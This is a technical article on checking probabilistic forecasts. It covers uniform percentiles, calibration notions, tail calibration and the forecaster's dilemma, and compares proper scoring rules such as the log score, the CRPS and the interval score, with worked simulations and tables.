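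Tesso and Vehtari recommend starting with the sampled posterior p-value, because it takes the least computation, and moving to a more computationally demanding check only if the model passes. For leave-one-out percentiles they suggest POT-C in general and PIET-C for faults in the tails. The documentation of bayesplot, a plotting package from the developers of the modelling software Stan, recommends the new tests for most applications. As of version 1.16.0, however, the package still defaults to the older bands, which assume independence.

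## What can uniform percentiles fail to reveal?

Uniform percentiles do not show that forecasts are correct. Correct forecasts produce them, but so can a forecaster who ignores useful information or one whose errors cancel out over many forecasts.

### Three forecasters with uniform percentiles

Gneiting and colleagues simulated 10,000 days. For each day, they drew a mean μ from a standard normal distribution, then drew the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. One can think of μ as everything a forecaster can learn about tomorrow from today's weather map. In the table, N(m, s²) stands for a normal distribution with mean m and variance s².

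| Forecaster | Forecast | Inside 50% intervals | Inside 90% intervals | Average width of 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | N(μ, 1) | 51.2% | 90.0% | 3.29 |
| Climatological | N(0, 2) | 51.3% | 90.7% | 4.65 |
| Unfocused | Equal mixture of N(μ, 1) and N(μ ± 1, 1) | 50.1% | 90.1% | 3.68 |

The ideal forecaster sees μ and issues the true distribution. The climatological forecaster ignores μ and issues the long-run distribution of outcomes, N(0, 2), every day. The variance is 2 because the variance of μ adds to the variance of the outcome around μ. The climatological forecaster's percentiles are uniform because the outcomes do follow this distribution in the long run, but its intervals are 41% wider than the ideal forecaster's.

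The unfocused forecaster sees μ but averages the true distribution with a copy shifted one unit up or down, depending on a coin toss. Every forecast is therefore wrong, because its centre is half a unit too high or too low and its standard deviation is 1.12 instead of 1.

The 90% quantile illustrates why the percentiles are still uniform. When the shift is upward, this quantile is μ + 1.94, and 97.4% of outcomes fall at or below it. When the shift is downward, the whole forecast is one unit lower, so the quantile is μ + 0.94, and 82.6% of outcomes fall at or below it. The average of these two percentages is 90%.

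The same thing happens at every level. Let q be the p-quantile of the upward forecast, so that

½[Φ(q − μ) + Φ(q − μ − 1)] = p.

The p-quantile of the downward forecast is q − 1. The outcome is at or below q with probability Φ(q − μ), and at or below q − 1 with probability Φ(q − μ − 1). The two kinds of day are equally common, so the overall share of percentiles at or below p is the average of these probabilities, which is p.

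### What sharpness and marginal calibration add

Comparing interval widths separates the three forecasters and requires no outcomes. The wind-farm data that Gneiting and colleagues analysed provide a real example. One method took the latest wind speed as its central forecast and added a spread based on 19 recent errors. Another also used measurements from two nearby weather towers. Both produced histograms that looked uniform, and their 90% intervals covered 89.2% and 88.4% of outcomes, respectively. But the average interval width was 7.51 metres per second for the first method and 5.31 for the second.

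*Marginal calibration* compares the average of all the predictive distributions with the distribution of all the outcomes. In the simulation, 1.7% of outcomes should be above 3. The unfocused forecaster gives outcomes above 3 an average probability of 2.9%, so over 10,000 days its forecasts imply about 287 such outcomes, but only about 170 occur. The climatological and ideal forecasters both pass this check.

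Marginal calibration is a weak check by itself. A forecaster who reverses the sign of μ and issues N(−μ, 1) also passes, because the average forecast is still N(0, 2). This forecaster's 90% intervals contain only 54% of outcomes, so a percentile check detects the error.

Even among forecasters with uniform percentiles, the one with the narrowest distributions may not be the best. Gneiting and colleagues give an example. Suppose outcomes are normal around 0, with a standard deviation of 1 on noisy days and 0.1 on quiet days, and the two kinds of day are equally common. On noisy days a forecaster issues an equal mixture of N(0, 1) and N(0, 0.3²), and on quiet days the same distribution shrunk by a factor of three. The percentiles are exactly uniform, and the forecaster's 90% intervals average 1.71 in width, compared with 1.81 for the true distributions. But the forecaster's intervals contain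 80% of outcomes on noisy days and nearly 100% on quiet days.

### Errors that cancel between groups

Pooling forecasts can also hide errors in opposite directions. Suppose parcels always arrive between 1 pm and 2 pm, spread evenly over the hour. For each parcel, one depot forecasts a uniform distribution from 1 pm to 3 pm, and another forecasts one from noon to 2 pm. Every parcel from the first depot arrives before its forecast median, and u is uniform between 0 and 0.5. Every parcel from the second arrives after its median, and u is uniform between 0.5 and 1. If the depots send equally many parcels, the pooled values of u are exactly uniform, and so are the values of v.

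Folding hides this error even within a single depot, so an assessor has to look at u, separately for each depot.

The fourth forecaster in the simulation, based on an example by Hamill, shows how hard such errors can be to detect in pooled data. This forecaster assigns each forecast at random to one of three students. One student's forecasts are half a unit too high, another's are half a unit too low, and the third's have a standard deviation of 1.3 instead of 1. The pooled distribution of u departs from uniformity by at most 0.0032. The 5% Kolmogorov–Smirnov band would shrink to that size only after about 180,000 outcomes. For either biased student alone, the band would shrink to the size of that student's departure from uniformity after about 50 outcomes.

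As with seasonal biases, the remedy is to check the percentiles within groups chosen beforehand. Besides season, the groups can be based on the width of the forecast, how far ahead it is made, or the terrain. For example, *CNN-based Surface Temperature Forecasts with Ensemble Numerical Weather Prediction* (2025) plots separate rank histograms for land above and below 200 metres. Grouping by forecast width would reveal that the forecaster was overconfident on noisy days.

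The error can stay hidden if the forecasts are grouped by the wrong variable. Strähl and Ziegel (2017), in *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, prove that the unfocused forecaster's percentiles stay uniform even among days with the same μ, because the coin toss is independent of μ. Grouping by the centre of the forecast reveals the error. A forecast centred on 2 came either from μ = 1.5 with an upward shift or from μ = 2.5 with a downward one. Values of μ near 1.5 are about seven times as common as values near 2.5, so the forecast is probably too high. Among forecasts centred above 1, only 38% of outcomes are above the forecast median.

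This check requires much more data than a check for gross errors. About 130 forecasts centred above 1 would give an 80% chance of detecting that the share differs from 50%. Because only 19% of forecasts are centred that high, the assessor would need almost 700 in total.

Combining several groupings quickly leaves few forecasts in each group. Three widths, three lead times and four seasons make 36 groups, so 1,000 forecasts provide about 28 per group. The standard error for the coverage of 90% intervals then rises from 0.9 percentage points to 5.7.

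The information available to the forecaster also matters. On days when μ is 1, 84% of outcomes are above the climatological forecaster's median, so the forecaster left useful information unused. The forecast still doesn't mislead a user who sees nothing else, because the outcomes on all the days with that forecast follow N(0, 2).

### From auto-calibration down to uniform percentiles

The climatological forecaster, unlike the unfocused one, is *auto-calibrated*, which means that among all the occasions on which it issues a particular distribution, the outcomes follow that distribution. In symbols, P(Y ≤ y | F) = F(y) for every y. Resin and colleagues place auto-calibration at the top of an ordering of calibration notions. For continuous forecasts, the main notions differ in how finely the assessor groups the forecasts before comparing them with outcomes.

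| Notion | Forecasts sorted by | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-calibration | The whole distribution | Outcomes follow that distribution |
| Quantile calibration | The stated p-quantile | A share p of outcomes is at or below it |
| Threshold calibration | The stated probability of a value at or below t | That share of outcomes is at or below t |
| Probabilistic calibration | Nothing | A share p of outcomes is at or below their own p-quantiles |
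| Marginal calibration | Nothing | The share at or below t equals the average stated probability |

Each requirement must hold for every p or every t. Auto-calibration implies all the others. Quantile calibration implies probabilistic calibration, because a share that is right in every group is right overall, and threshold calibration implies marginal calibration for the same reason. Probabilistic and marginal calibration do not imply each other. Of the two, the unfocused forecaster has only probabilistic calibration, and the forecaster who reads the map backwards has only marginal calibration.

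A forecast can pass both of these weaker checks and still not be auto-calibrated. Gneiting and Resin (2021) prove this with a small example in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*. Suppose a river's peak level always falls in one of three one-metre bands, with the probability spread evenly within each band. A forecaster issues three different forecasts equally often. All figures are percentages.

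| Forecast for low, middle and high band | What happens | Percentiles in each quarter of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| 50, 25, 25 | 50, 10, 40 | 25, 25, 10, 40 |
| 25, 50, 25 | 10, 80, 10 | 10, 40, 40, 10 |
| 25, 25, 50 | 40, 10, 50 | 40, 10, 25, 25 |
| Average: 33, 33, 33 | 33, 33, 33 | 25, 25, 25, 25 |

The pooled percentiles are uniform and the average forecast matches the average outcome. But two different forecasts both give the high band a 25% chance, when its true chance is 40% with one and 10% with the other. Grouping all the forecasts that give the high band 25% would not reveal this, because the two true chances average 25%. The assessor has to separate the forecasts by their whole distribution.

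That is rarely possible with real numerical forecasts, because few distributions are issued more than once. Resin and colleagues consider auto-calibration very difficult, if not impossible, to check for such forecasts. Strähl and Ziegel are more optimistic, and one of their tests uses logistic regression to check whether the chance that the outcome falls at or below the forecast quantile varies with the quantile's value. A rejection is good evidence against auto-calibration, but a pass is less informative, because a regression on quantiles can miss errors that depend on other features of the forecast.

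For yes-or-no events the difficulty disappears. The whole forecast is then a single probability, and uniform randomised percentiles are equivalent to auto-calibration.

### Unreliable tails

Uniform percentiles also provide little assurance about rare events. Suppose a forecaster's distributions are right except at the top, where values with a stated chance of one in 1,000 occur once in 200. This error would badly mislead someone building flood defences, but it changes the distribution of u by only 0.4 percentage points. The 5% band is that narrow only with about 115,000 outcomes.

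In this case the percentiles are at least slightly non-uniform. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025) prove in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* that forecasts can be unreliable for extremes even when the percentiles are exactly uniform. Their example has the same structure as the two depots. The true chance that a parcel arrives after 1:54 pm is 10%, but one depot forecasts 55% and the other 5%, an average of 30%. For arrivals after 1:59 pm, the true chance is 1.7% and the average forecast is 26%.

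### Selecting cases by their outcome

Checking the percentiles of only the extreme outcomes makes even a perfect forecaster look bad. As with the storms that intensified rapidly, selecting extreme outcomes also selects chance deviations above μ that nobody could predict. Among the largest 5% of outcomes in the simulation, those above 2.33, 97.5% are above the ideal forecaster's median, 59% have u above 0.9, and 40% have u above 0.95.

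A bad forecaster can look better when only the largest outcomes are checked. If someone adds 1.5 to every ideal forecast, the forecasts are far too high overall, and only 7% of all outcomes fall above the forecast median. But among the largest 5% of outcomes, 47% do, so the forecasts appear almost unbiased.

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) reports the same reversal with point forecasts. It compares a perfect forecaster with an "extremist" who adds 2.5 to every forecast. The perfect forecaster had the lower average absolute error over all outcomes (0.64 against 2.51), but the extremist had the lower error among the largest 5% of outcomes (1.16 against 1.35). The paper calls this the forecaster's dilemma because the public tends to judge forecasters only after a disaster, which rewards those who always predict one.

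Lerch and colleagues therefore advise against grouping cases by outcome, and show that grouping them by forecast avoids the problem.

### Percentiles within the tail

If the question really is about extreme outcomes, the assessor has to restrict the forecast in the same way as the outcomes. For an outcome y above a threshold t, the *conditional percentile* is

uₜ = (F(y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t)).

The conditional percentile is the outcome's percentile within the part of the predictive distribution above t. Suppose the ideal forecaster issues N(1, 1), the threshold is 2.33 and the outcome is 3. The ordinary percentile is 0.98, but the conditional one is 0.75, because the forecaster gave an outcome above 2.33 a 75% chance of being 3 or lower. If the forecasts are right, an outcome that exceeds t is a random draw from the part of F above t, so the conditional percentiles are uniform.

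These percentiles come from different cases than those at the right-hand end of an ordinary histogram. A value of u above 0.95 means the outcome was high relative to its forecast, which could happen on an unexpectedly mild day in January. A threshold of 30 °C selects hot days, including those that were forecast to be hot. *Weighted verification tools to evaluate univariate and multivariate forecasts* (Allen, Bhend and colleagues, 2022) introduced histograms for checking calibration given particular outcomes, and applied its methods to forecasts of extreme heat in Switzerland.

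Conditional percentiles measure only how severe the extremes are, not how often they happen. A forecaster who doubles the probability of every value above t would have the same conditional percentiles as before. The definition of *tail calibration* by Allen, Koh and colleagues therefore also requires the *occurrence ratio*,

(number of outcomes above t) / (sum of the forecast probabilities of exceeding t),

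to approach 1 as t rises towards the highest possible outcome. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, use a simpler version with a fixed t. The forecaster who adds 1.5 to every forecast fails this requirement clearly, giving an average probability of 28% to outcomes above 2.33 when only 5% occur.

Choosing t involves a compromise, because a higher threshold leaves fewer conditional percentiles to check. If only 5% of outcomes exceed t, 1,000 forecasts yield 50. A 20-member weather ensemble may have no members above t, and then the conditional percentile is undefined unless the analyst first fits a smooth curve to the ensemble.

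Wessel and colleagues tested three types of model for wind speeds in the United Kingdom, from simple formulas to neural networks that generate samples. None was tail calibrated, and making the models more flexible did not fix this. Adding a penalty for tail miscalibration during training made forecasts of extreme winds more reliable but worsened overall calibration.

*Quantile recalibration*, the standard method for correcting forecasts afterwards, estimates the distribution function T of past percentiles and replaces each forecast F(y) with T(F(y)). This makes the pooled percentiles approximately uniform on the data used to estimate T, whatever the original forecasts' errors. Wessel and Allen (2026), in *Towards Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Events of Interest via Outcome-Conditional Recalibration*, show that the corrected forecasts can still be unreliable for particular ranges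 of outcomes. They instead correct the conditional percentiles separately in each range, then rescale the forecasts so that the average forecast probability of each range matches how often outcomes fall in it. For day-ahead electricity prices, this made forecasts of negative prices much better calibrated, with almost no loss of overall accuracy.

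## How does a percentile check differ from a proper scoring rule?

A percentile check compares one forecaster's record with a fixed standard, the uniform distribution. A *scoring rule* instead gives each forecast a number based on the predicted distribution and the outcome, and an assessor averages these numbers to rank forecasters. In this section, lower scores are better.

A scoring rule S is *proper* if no forecast has a lower expected score than the distribution G that the outcomes really come from:

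E S(G, Y) ≤ E S(F, Y) for every F, when Y is a draw from G.

A scoring rule is *strictly proper* if, when the outcome is drawn from a distribution G, every forecast other than G has a worse expected score. A forecaster who believes G therefore expects to score best by reporting G. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen write that propriety encourages honesty and prevents hedging.

### The log score, the CRPS and the interval score

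The *log score* is the negative logarithm of the forecast density f at the outcome:

LogS(F, y) = −ln f(y).

It rewards a high density at the outcome and ignores the rest of the distribution.

The *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) is

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|,

where 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if the outcome is at or below x and 0 otherwise, and X and X′ are independent draws from F. It rewards placing probability close to the outcome. It has the same units as the outcome, and for a point forecast it equals the absolute error.

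The *interval score* needs only a central interval at level λ, from l to r:

IS(l, r; y) = (r − l) + 2/(1 − λ) × (distance from y to the interval, or 0 if y is inside).

It rewards narrow intervals that contain the outcome or only just miss it. At the 90% level, the multiplier 2/(1 − λ) is 20.

A short calculation shows why each score is proper. For the log score, the expected loss from reporting F instead of G is ∫ g ln(g/f), where f and g are the densities of F and G. This is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, and it is never negative. For the CRPS, the expected squared difference at any x is (F(x) − G(x))² + G(x)(1 − G(x)), which is lowest when F(x) = G(x). For the interval score, raising the upper end by a small amount d adds d to the width and reduces the penalty by 2d/(1 − λ) whenever the outcome is higher still. The added width equals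 the expected reduction in the penalty when the chance of a higher outcome is (1 − λ)/2, as it is at the upper end of a central interval.

The CRPS combines the interval scores at all levels, because it equals the integral of ((1 − λ)/2) × IS over λ from 0 to 1. Bosse and colleagues use the same relationship to score forecasts that consist of a few quantiles. Their weighted interval score approaches the CRPS as the number of evenly spaced intervals grows.

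### Why v is not a proper score

A low v means that the outcome was close to the forecast's median, but v is not a proper score because forecasters can lower it by issuing a wider distribution than they believe. For example, if the outcome is 1 and two forecasters issued normal distributions centred on 0, the one with the larger standard deviation gets the lower v.

| Forecast | v | Log density at the outcome | CRPS | 90% interval score |
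|---|---|---|---|---|
| N(0, 1) | 0.68 | −1.42 | 0.60 | 3.3 |
| N(0, 3²) | 0.26 | −2.07 | 0.83 | 9.9 |

The wide forecast has the lower v but does worse on all three scores. Widening it further would bring v as close to 0 as the forecaster liked. If the outcomes come from N(0, 1), v averages 0.5 for the correct forecast and 0.20 for the wide one, so a forecaster paid for low values of v would exaggerate the uncertainty.

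A proper score can favour the wider forecast. If the outcome is more than 1.57 from 0, the wide forecast has the better log score. This happens 12% of the time even when N(0, 1) is the true distribution, although the correct forecast still has the better score on average.

Choosing a different function of v doesn't help. Suppose the penalty is g(v), such as the distance of v from 0.5. An honest and correct forecaster has uniform values of v, so the expected penalty is the average of g between 0 and 1. But a dishonest forecaster can make v equal a chosen value c for every plausible outcome, by placing probability (1 + c)/2 below all those outcomes and the rest above them. Unless g is constant, this forecaster can choose a c where g is below its average and get a lower expected penalty than the honest one. The same argument rules out any function of u.

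A forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can still produce a perfect percentile histogram. Each day the forecaster draws a random number R between 0 and 1, then forecasts a temperature of −50 °C with probability R and 60 °C with probability 1 − R. Any real temperature lies between the two, so its percentile is R, and over many days the percentiles are uniform. But these forecasts have an average CRPS of about 37 °C, far worse than the 1.7 °C for a correct normal forecast with a standard deviation of 3 °C.

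### Ranking forecasters and diagnosing their errors

In the simulation by Gneiting and colleagues, all four forecasters had nearly uniform percentiles, but their scores differed clearly. The average CRPS was 0.56 for the forecaster who issued the true distributions, 0.61 for the one with the three students, 0.63 for the unfocused forecaster, and 0.78 for the climatological forecaster. The log score ranked them in the same order.

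A score by itself does not show whether a forecast is good, or what is wrong with it. Three very different forecasters can have the same average log score of 2.04. The first issues N(0, 1) when the true standard deviation is 1.5. The second issues N(0, 1) when the true mean is 1.12. The third issues the correct distribution, but for a more variable quantity, with a standard deviation of 1.87. The histogram of u is U-shaped for the first forecaster, slopes upward for the second and is flat for the third.

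Two proper scores can also disagree about which of two wrong forecasts is better. The next table gives the average scores of three normal forecasts centred on 0 when the outcomes are drawn from N(0, 1).

| Forecast standard deviation | Log score | CRPS | 90% interval score | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.23 | 0.61 | 6.3 | 59% |
| 1 (correct) | 1.42 | 0.56 | 4.1 | 90% |
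| 2 | 1.74 | 0.66 | 6.6 | 99.9% |

All three scores rank the correct forecast first. But the log score ranks the forecast that is too wide above the one that is too narrow, and the CRPS and the interval score do the opposite. Bosse and colleagues suggest that someone planning hospital capacity might want the log score's heavier penalty for overconfidence, since running out of beds is worse than having spare ones.

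The log score also doesn't depend on how far the rest of the forecast lies from the outcome. In an example from Bosse and colleagues, two people forecast how many goals a football team will score, and both give a 35% chance to two, the actual result. The first puts most of the remaining probability on numbers close to two, while the second puts much of it on numbers further away. Their log scores are equal, but the second forecaster's CRPS is worse.

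Coverage is not a proper score either, which is one reason two models in QuantSightBench could rank in one order by coverage and the opposite order by interval score. A forecaster can get exactly 90% coverage by issuing an interval wide enough to be sure of containing the outcome on nine days out of ten, and one that cannot contain it on the tenth.

### What uneven percentiles cost in log score

For continuous forecasts, the distribution of u determines how much the log score would improve if someone corrected the forecasts. Suppose the percentiles have density h and cumulative distribution function H. Quantile recalibration replaces each forecast F(y) with H(F(y)). By the chain rule, the corrected density is

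h(F(y)) × f(y),

so the log density at the outcome rises by ln h(u). The outcomes' percentiles have density h, so the average gain is

∫ h(u) ln h(u) du,

with u running from 0 to 1. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the percentiles' distribution from the uniform one. It is zero if the percentiles are uniform and positive otherwise. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts of epidemics* (2021) derives the same identity and uses it to estimate how much recalibration would improve a forecaster's log score.

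When the true standard deviation is 1.5 and the forecast one is 1, the gain is

½(1.5² − 1 − ln 1.5²) = 0.22 nats,

where a nat is one unit of natural logarithm. The corrected forecasts give the outcomes about 25% more density, as a geometric average. If the forecast is instead too wide by the same factor, the gain is 0.13 nats.

Folding the percentiles can lose part of this gain. A correction based only on the distribution of v treats both tails alike, and its average gain is the divergence of v from uniform. If the forecast's only fault is that it is too narrow, this gain is still 0.22 nats. If the width is right but the true mean is one standard deviation above the forecast mean, a correction based on u gains 0.50 nats and one based on v gains only 0.16, because v does not show which way to shift the forecast.

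The identity assumes that H is the true distribution of the percentiles and does not change. An analyst has to estimate H from past outcomes, and an estimate that fits random bumps in the histogram can make new forecasts worse. According to *Probabilistic Recalibration of Forecasts* (2019), the analyst can estimate the expected gain and its uncertainty in advance, and confidence that the gain is positive grows with the square root of the number of past forecasts.

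Recalibration improves a forecaster's score only by correcting errors that show up in the pooled percentiles. The unfocused forecaster's percentiles are uniform, so the expected improvement from recalibration is zero, even though this forecaster's log score in the simulation was 0.12 worse than the score of the forecaster who issued the true distributions.

### Splitting a mean score into three parts

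A *score decomposition* separates calibration from the other things that affect a score. It compares the forecasts' mean score with the mean scores of two alternatives. One is the recalibrated forecast, meaning the distribution that outcomes follow when the forecaster issues a given forecast. The other is a constant forecast, the overall distribution of outcomes.

- *Miscalibration* is the forecasts' score minus the recalibrated score.
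- *Discrimination* is the constant forecast's score minus the recalibrated score. It measures how well the forecasts distinguish occasions with different prospects.
- *Uncertainty* is the constant forecast's score, which depends only on the outcomes.

It follows that

mean score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

When outcomes come from N(μ, 1), as in the simulation, the exact expected CRPS of four forecasters splits up as follows.

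| Forecast | Mean CRPS | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution, N(μ, 1) | 0.564 | 0 | 0.234 | 0.798 |
| Long-run distribution, N(0, 2) | 0.798 | 0 | 0 | 0.798 |
| Too narrow, N(μ, 0.5²) | 0.610 | 0.046 | 0.234 | 0.798 |
| Map read backwards, N(−μ, 1) | 1.390 | 0.826 | 0.234 | 0.798 |

The last forecaster has the worst score but discriminates as well as the first. Someone who knew the sign was reversed could turn the last forecaster's forecasts into perfect ones, while only new information would improve the second forecaster's.

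Gneiting and Resin apply the decomposition to the squared errors of two models that predict butterfly populations on a logarithmic scale. With the terms in the order miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty, the simpler model's mean squared error is 0.031 − 0.461 + 0.693 = 0.263, and the better model's is 0.033 − 0.502 + 0.693 = 0.224. The improvement came entirely from discrimination, since the better model's miscalibration was slightly higher.

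The decomposition is harder to calculate for whole distributions, because forecasters rarely issue the same one twice. If every forecast is different, the recalibrated version of each is its own outcome, with a CRPS of zero, and the entire score counts as miscalibration. In *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score*, Arnold, Walz and colleagues (2023) avoid this by requiring recalibration to preserve the order of the forecasts. If one forecast gives at least as high a probability as another of exceeding every threshold, the same must be true of their recalibrated versions. Their method picks the set of distributions with the lowest mean CRPS among those that meet this condition.

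One-day-ahead rainfall forecasts for Frankfurt Airport from a raw 52-member ensemble had a mean CRPS of 0.75 mm and an uncertainty term of 1.21 mm. The new method gives a miscalibration of 0.34 mm, which implies discrimination of 0.80 mm. An older method by Hersbach, which is popular for ensembles and closely related to the rank histogram, gives a miscalibration of only 0.08 mm. Arnold and colleagues show that Hersbach's discrimination term can be negative, and that uniform percentiles neither guarantee a zero miscalibration term nor follow from one.

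In four European cities, the raw ensembles discriminated well but were poorly calibrated. Statistical correction improved their scores considerably. Correction methods that assume a fixed distribution shape discriminated better, while flexible methods were better calibrated. Scores worsened at longer lead times because discrimination declined.

The new method cannot rank two normal forecasts with different standard deviations, because their cumulative distribution functions always cross. If most of the forecasts cross, the order condition hardly restricts the recalibration, and the method again counts nearly the whole score as miscalibration. Arnold and colleagues therefore compare such forecasts only over a limited range that includes all the outcomes. With limited data, even a perfect forecaster will appear slightly miscalibrated, because the recalibration also fits chance variation.

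### Units, difficulty and single outcomes

Changing the units of measurement changes a forecast's score but not the outcome's percentile. Switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit multiplies every CRPS by 1.8 and adds ln 1.8, or 0.59, to every log score. Neither change affects how forecasters rank on a single quantity. Taking logarithms of the quantity leaves the difference between two forecasters' log scores unchanged for every outcome, but it can change which of them has the lower CRPS.

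Units and scale matter more when an assessor averages scores over different quantities. A perfect normal forecast has an expected CRPS of 0.56 times its standard deviation. If weekly disease cases have a standard deviation of 1,000 in one region and 10 in another, the first region contributes 99% of a perfect forecaster's average CRPS. The log score is less sensitive to scale because it rises only with the logarithm of the standard deviation, but it is still higher for quantities that are harder to predict.

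Forecasters who answer different questions are therefore hard to compare. Suppose Anna answers only ten easy questions, with an average CRPS of 2.0. Ben averages 1.8 on the same ten and 9.0 on ten hard ones. His overall average of 5.4 is worse than Anna's, even though his average was better on the questions they both answered. Bosse and colleagues calculate the ratio of mean scores for each pair of forecasters on the questions both answered, then take the geometric mean of each forecaster's ratios. Another common approach is a *skill score*, which for the CRPS is one minus the forecaster's mean score divided by that of a reference forecast. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen warn that a skill score can be improper even when the underlying score is proper.

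A single extreme outcome can dominate the log score. If a forecaster issues N(0, 1) a hundred times and one outcome is 10, that outcome alone raises the average log score by about 0.5, more than twice the increase from getting every standard deviation wrong by a factor of 1.5. It raises the average CRPS by only 0.09. In a histogram of percentiles, the same outcome only adds one value to the last bin. The log score is infinite if the forecaster gave zero probability to what happened. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) reports a case from probability forecasts of solar flares in which one forecaster's mean log score and its miscalibration term were both infinite.

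This severity is sometimes useful. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen simulated 1,000 forecasts of outcomes from a Gumbel distribution, which is skewed. The true distribution ranked first on the log score but third on the CRPS, behind a Gumbel and a t distribution that they had fitted to training data. A chi-squared test on the percentiles also rejected the t distribution but not the true one. With a million forecasts, the Gumbel forecasts ranked best on the CRPS too. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen recommend using several scores together and reporting them with confidence intervals.

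### Why scores are weak at comparing tails

Suppose outcomes come from N(0, 1), and the forecast is a mixture of 99.9% N(0, 1) and 0.1% Cauchy, a distribution with very heavy tails. The mixture's density is at least 99.9% of the true density everywhere, so its expected log score is at most 0.001 worse. But the forecast chance of an outcome above 10 is about 1 in 30,000, while the true chance is less than 1 in 10²³.

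Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove that every proper score has this weakness. Write S(F, G) for the expected score of forecast F when outcomes come from G. Let G be the truth, H a distribution with a heavier tail, and F_ε the mixture (1 − ε)G + εH. If outcomes came from F_ε, then F_ε would be the best forecast, so S(F_ε, F_ε) ≤ S(G, F_ε). Splitting the outcomes on each side into those from G and those from H gives

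(1 − ε) S(F_ε, G) + ε S(F_ε, H) ≤ (1 − ε) S(G, G) + ε S(G, H).

Since S(F_ε, H) is at least S(H, H),

S(F_ε, G) − S(G, G) ≤ ε/(1 − ε) × [S(G, H) − S(H, H)].

If the scores in the brackets are finite, the right-hand side goes to zero as ε does. But far enough out, the tail of F_ε is always many times heavier than that of G.

The theorem concerns forecast tails that are too heavy. If the forecast tail is too light, the log score can give an enormous penalty, but only after an extreme outcome occurs. Even then, the CRPS barely changes. If the true distribution is N(0, 1) and a forecaster rules out everything above 4, the expected CRPS rises by about 10⁻¹⁰.

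Allen and colleagues proved that using several scores at once does not solve the problem, then proposed tail calibration as an alternative. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) repeats the warning for recent prediction models and adds that evaluating rare events can take large samples even with a suitable score. Percentile checks can also need large samples for rare events. Brehmer and Strokorb note that many users need something like a high quantile rather than the exact behaviour of the far tail, and proper scores exist for high quantiles.

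An assessor who cares about high values can also use a *threshold-weighted* CRPS, which integrates the squared difference only over values above a threshold t. This score is still proper. Calculating the ordinary CRPS only for outcomes that exceeded t, however, brings back the forecaster's dilemma, because forecasters then score best by reporting the true distribution with everything below t removed.

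### What each check detects

| Fault or question | Percentiles u | Two-sided values v | Coverage at one level | Proper score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasts too low or too high | Slope shows the direction | Can look like overconfidence, or stay uniform | Can be too low, or correct | Worse, with no sign of the cause |
| All forecasts too narrow or too wide | U shape or hump | Surplus near 1 or near 0 | Too low or too high | Worse, with no sign of the cause |
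| Errors that cancel across forecasts | Hidden unless the assessor groups the forecasts | Hidden, sometimes even within groups | Same as v | Worse than a correct forecast |
| Useful information ignored | Not detected | Not detected | Not detected | Worse than a forecast that uses it |
| Wrong far tail | Needs very many outcomes | Needs very many outcomes | Visible only at extreme levels | Often almost no difference |
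| Result for a correct forecast | Uniform | Uniform | The stated level | Depends on the quantity |
| Can it rank forecasters? | No | No | No | Yes, on the same questions |

### Sharpness subject to calibration

The rule that forecasters should maximise sharpness subject to calibration combines percentiles with interval widths. Gneiting and colleagues conjectured that following it is equivalent to issuing the true distributions, if the notion of calibration is strong enough. They proved a limited version for a forecaster who issues the same distribution every time. If the percentiles are uniform, the variance of that distribution is at least the average variance of the true distributions.

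For auto-calibrated forecasts, proper scores agree with the rule of preferring the sharper forecast. The expected CRPS is then ½ E|X − X′|, where X and X′ are independent draws from the same forecast, so it depends only on how spread out the forecasts are. For normal forecasts it is 0.56 times the average standard deviation, so the sharper of two auto-calibrated normal forecasters has the better expected CRPS.

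A proper score lets better discrimination offset poor calibration, but a percentile check does not. The forecaster who issued N(μ, 0.5²) had an expected CRPS of 0.610, better than the 0.798 of the calibrated long-run forecast, although only 59% of outcomes fell inside the 90% intervals. That ranking is reasonable for someone who wants forecasts close to the outcome. An engineer who needs the 90% intervals to contain 90% of outcomes should reject the narrow forecasts, or widen them before comparing scores.
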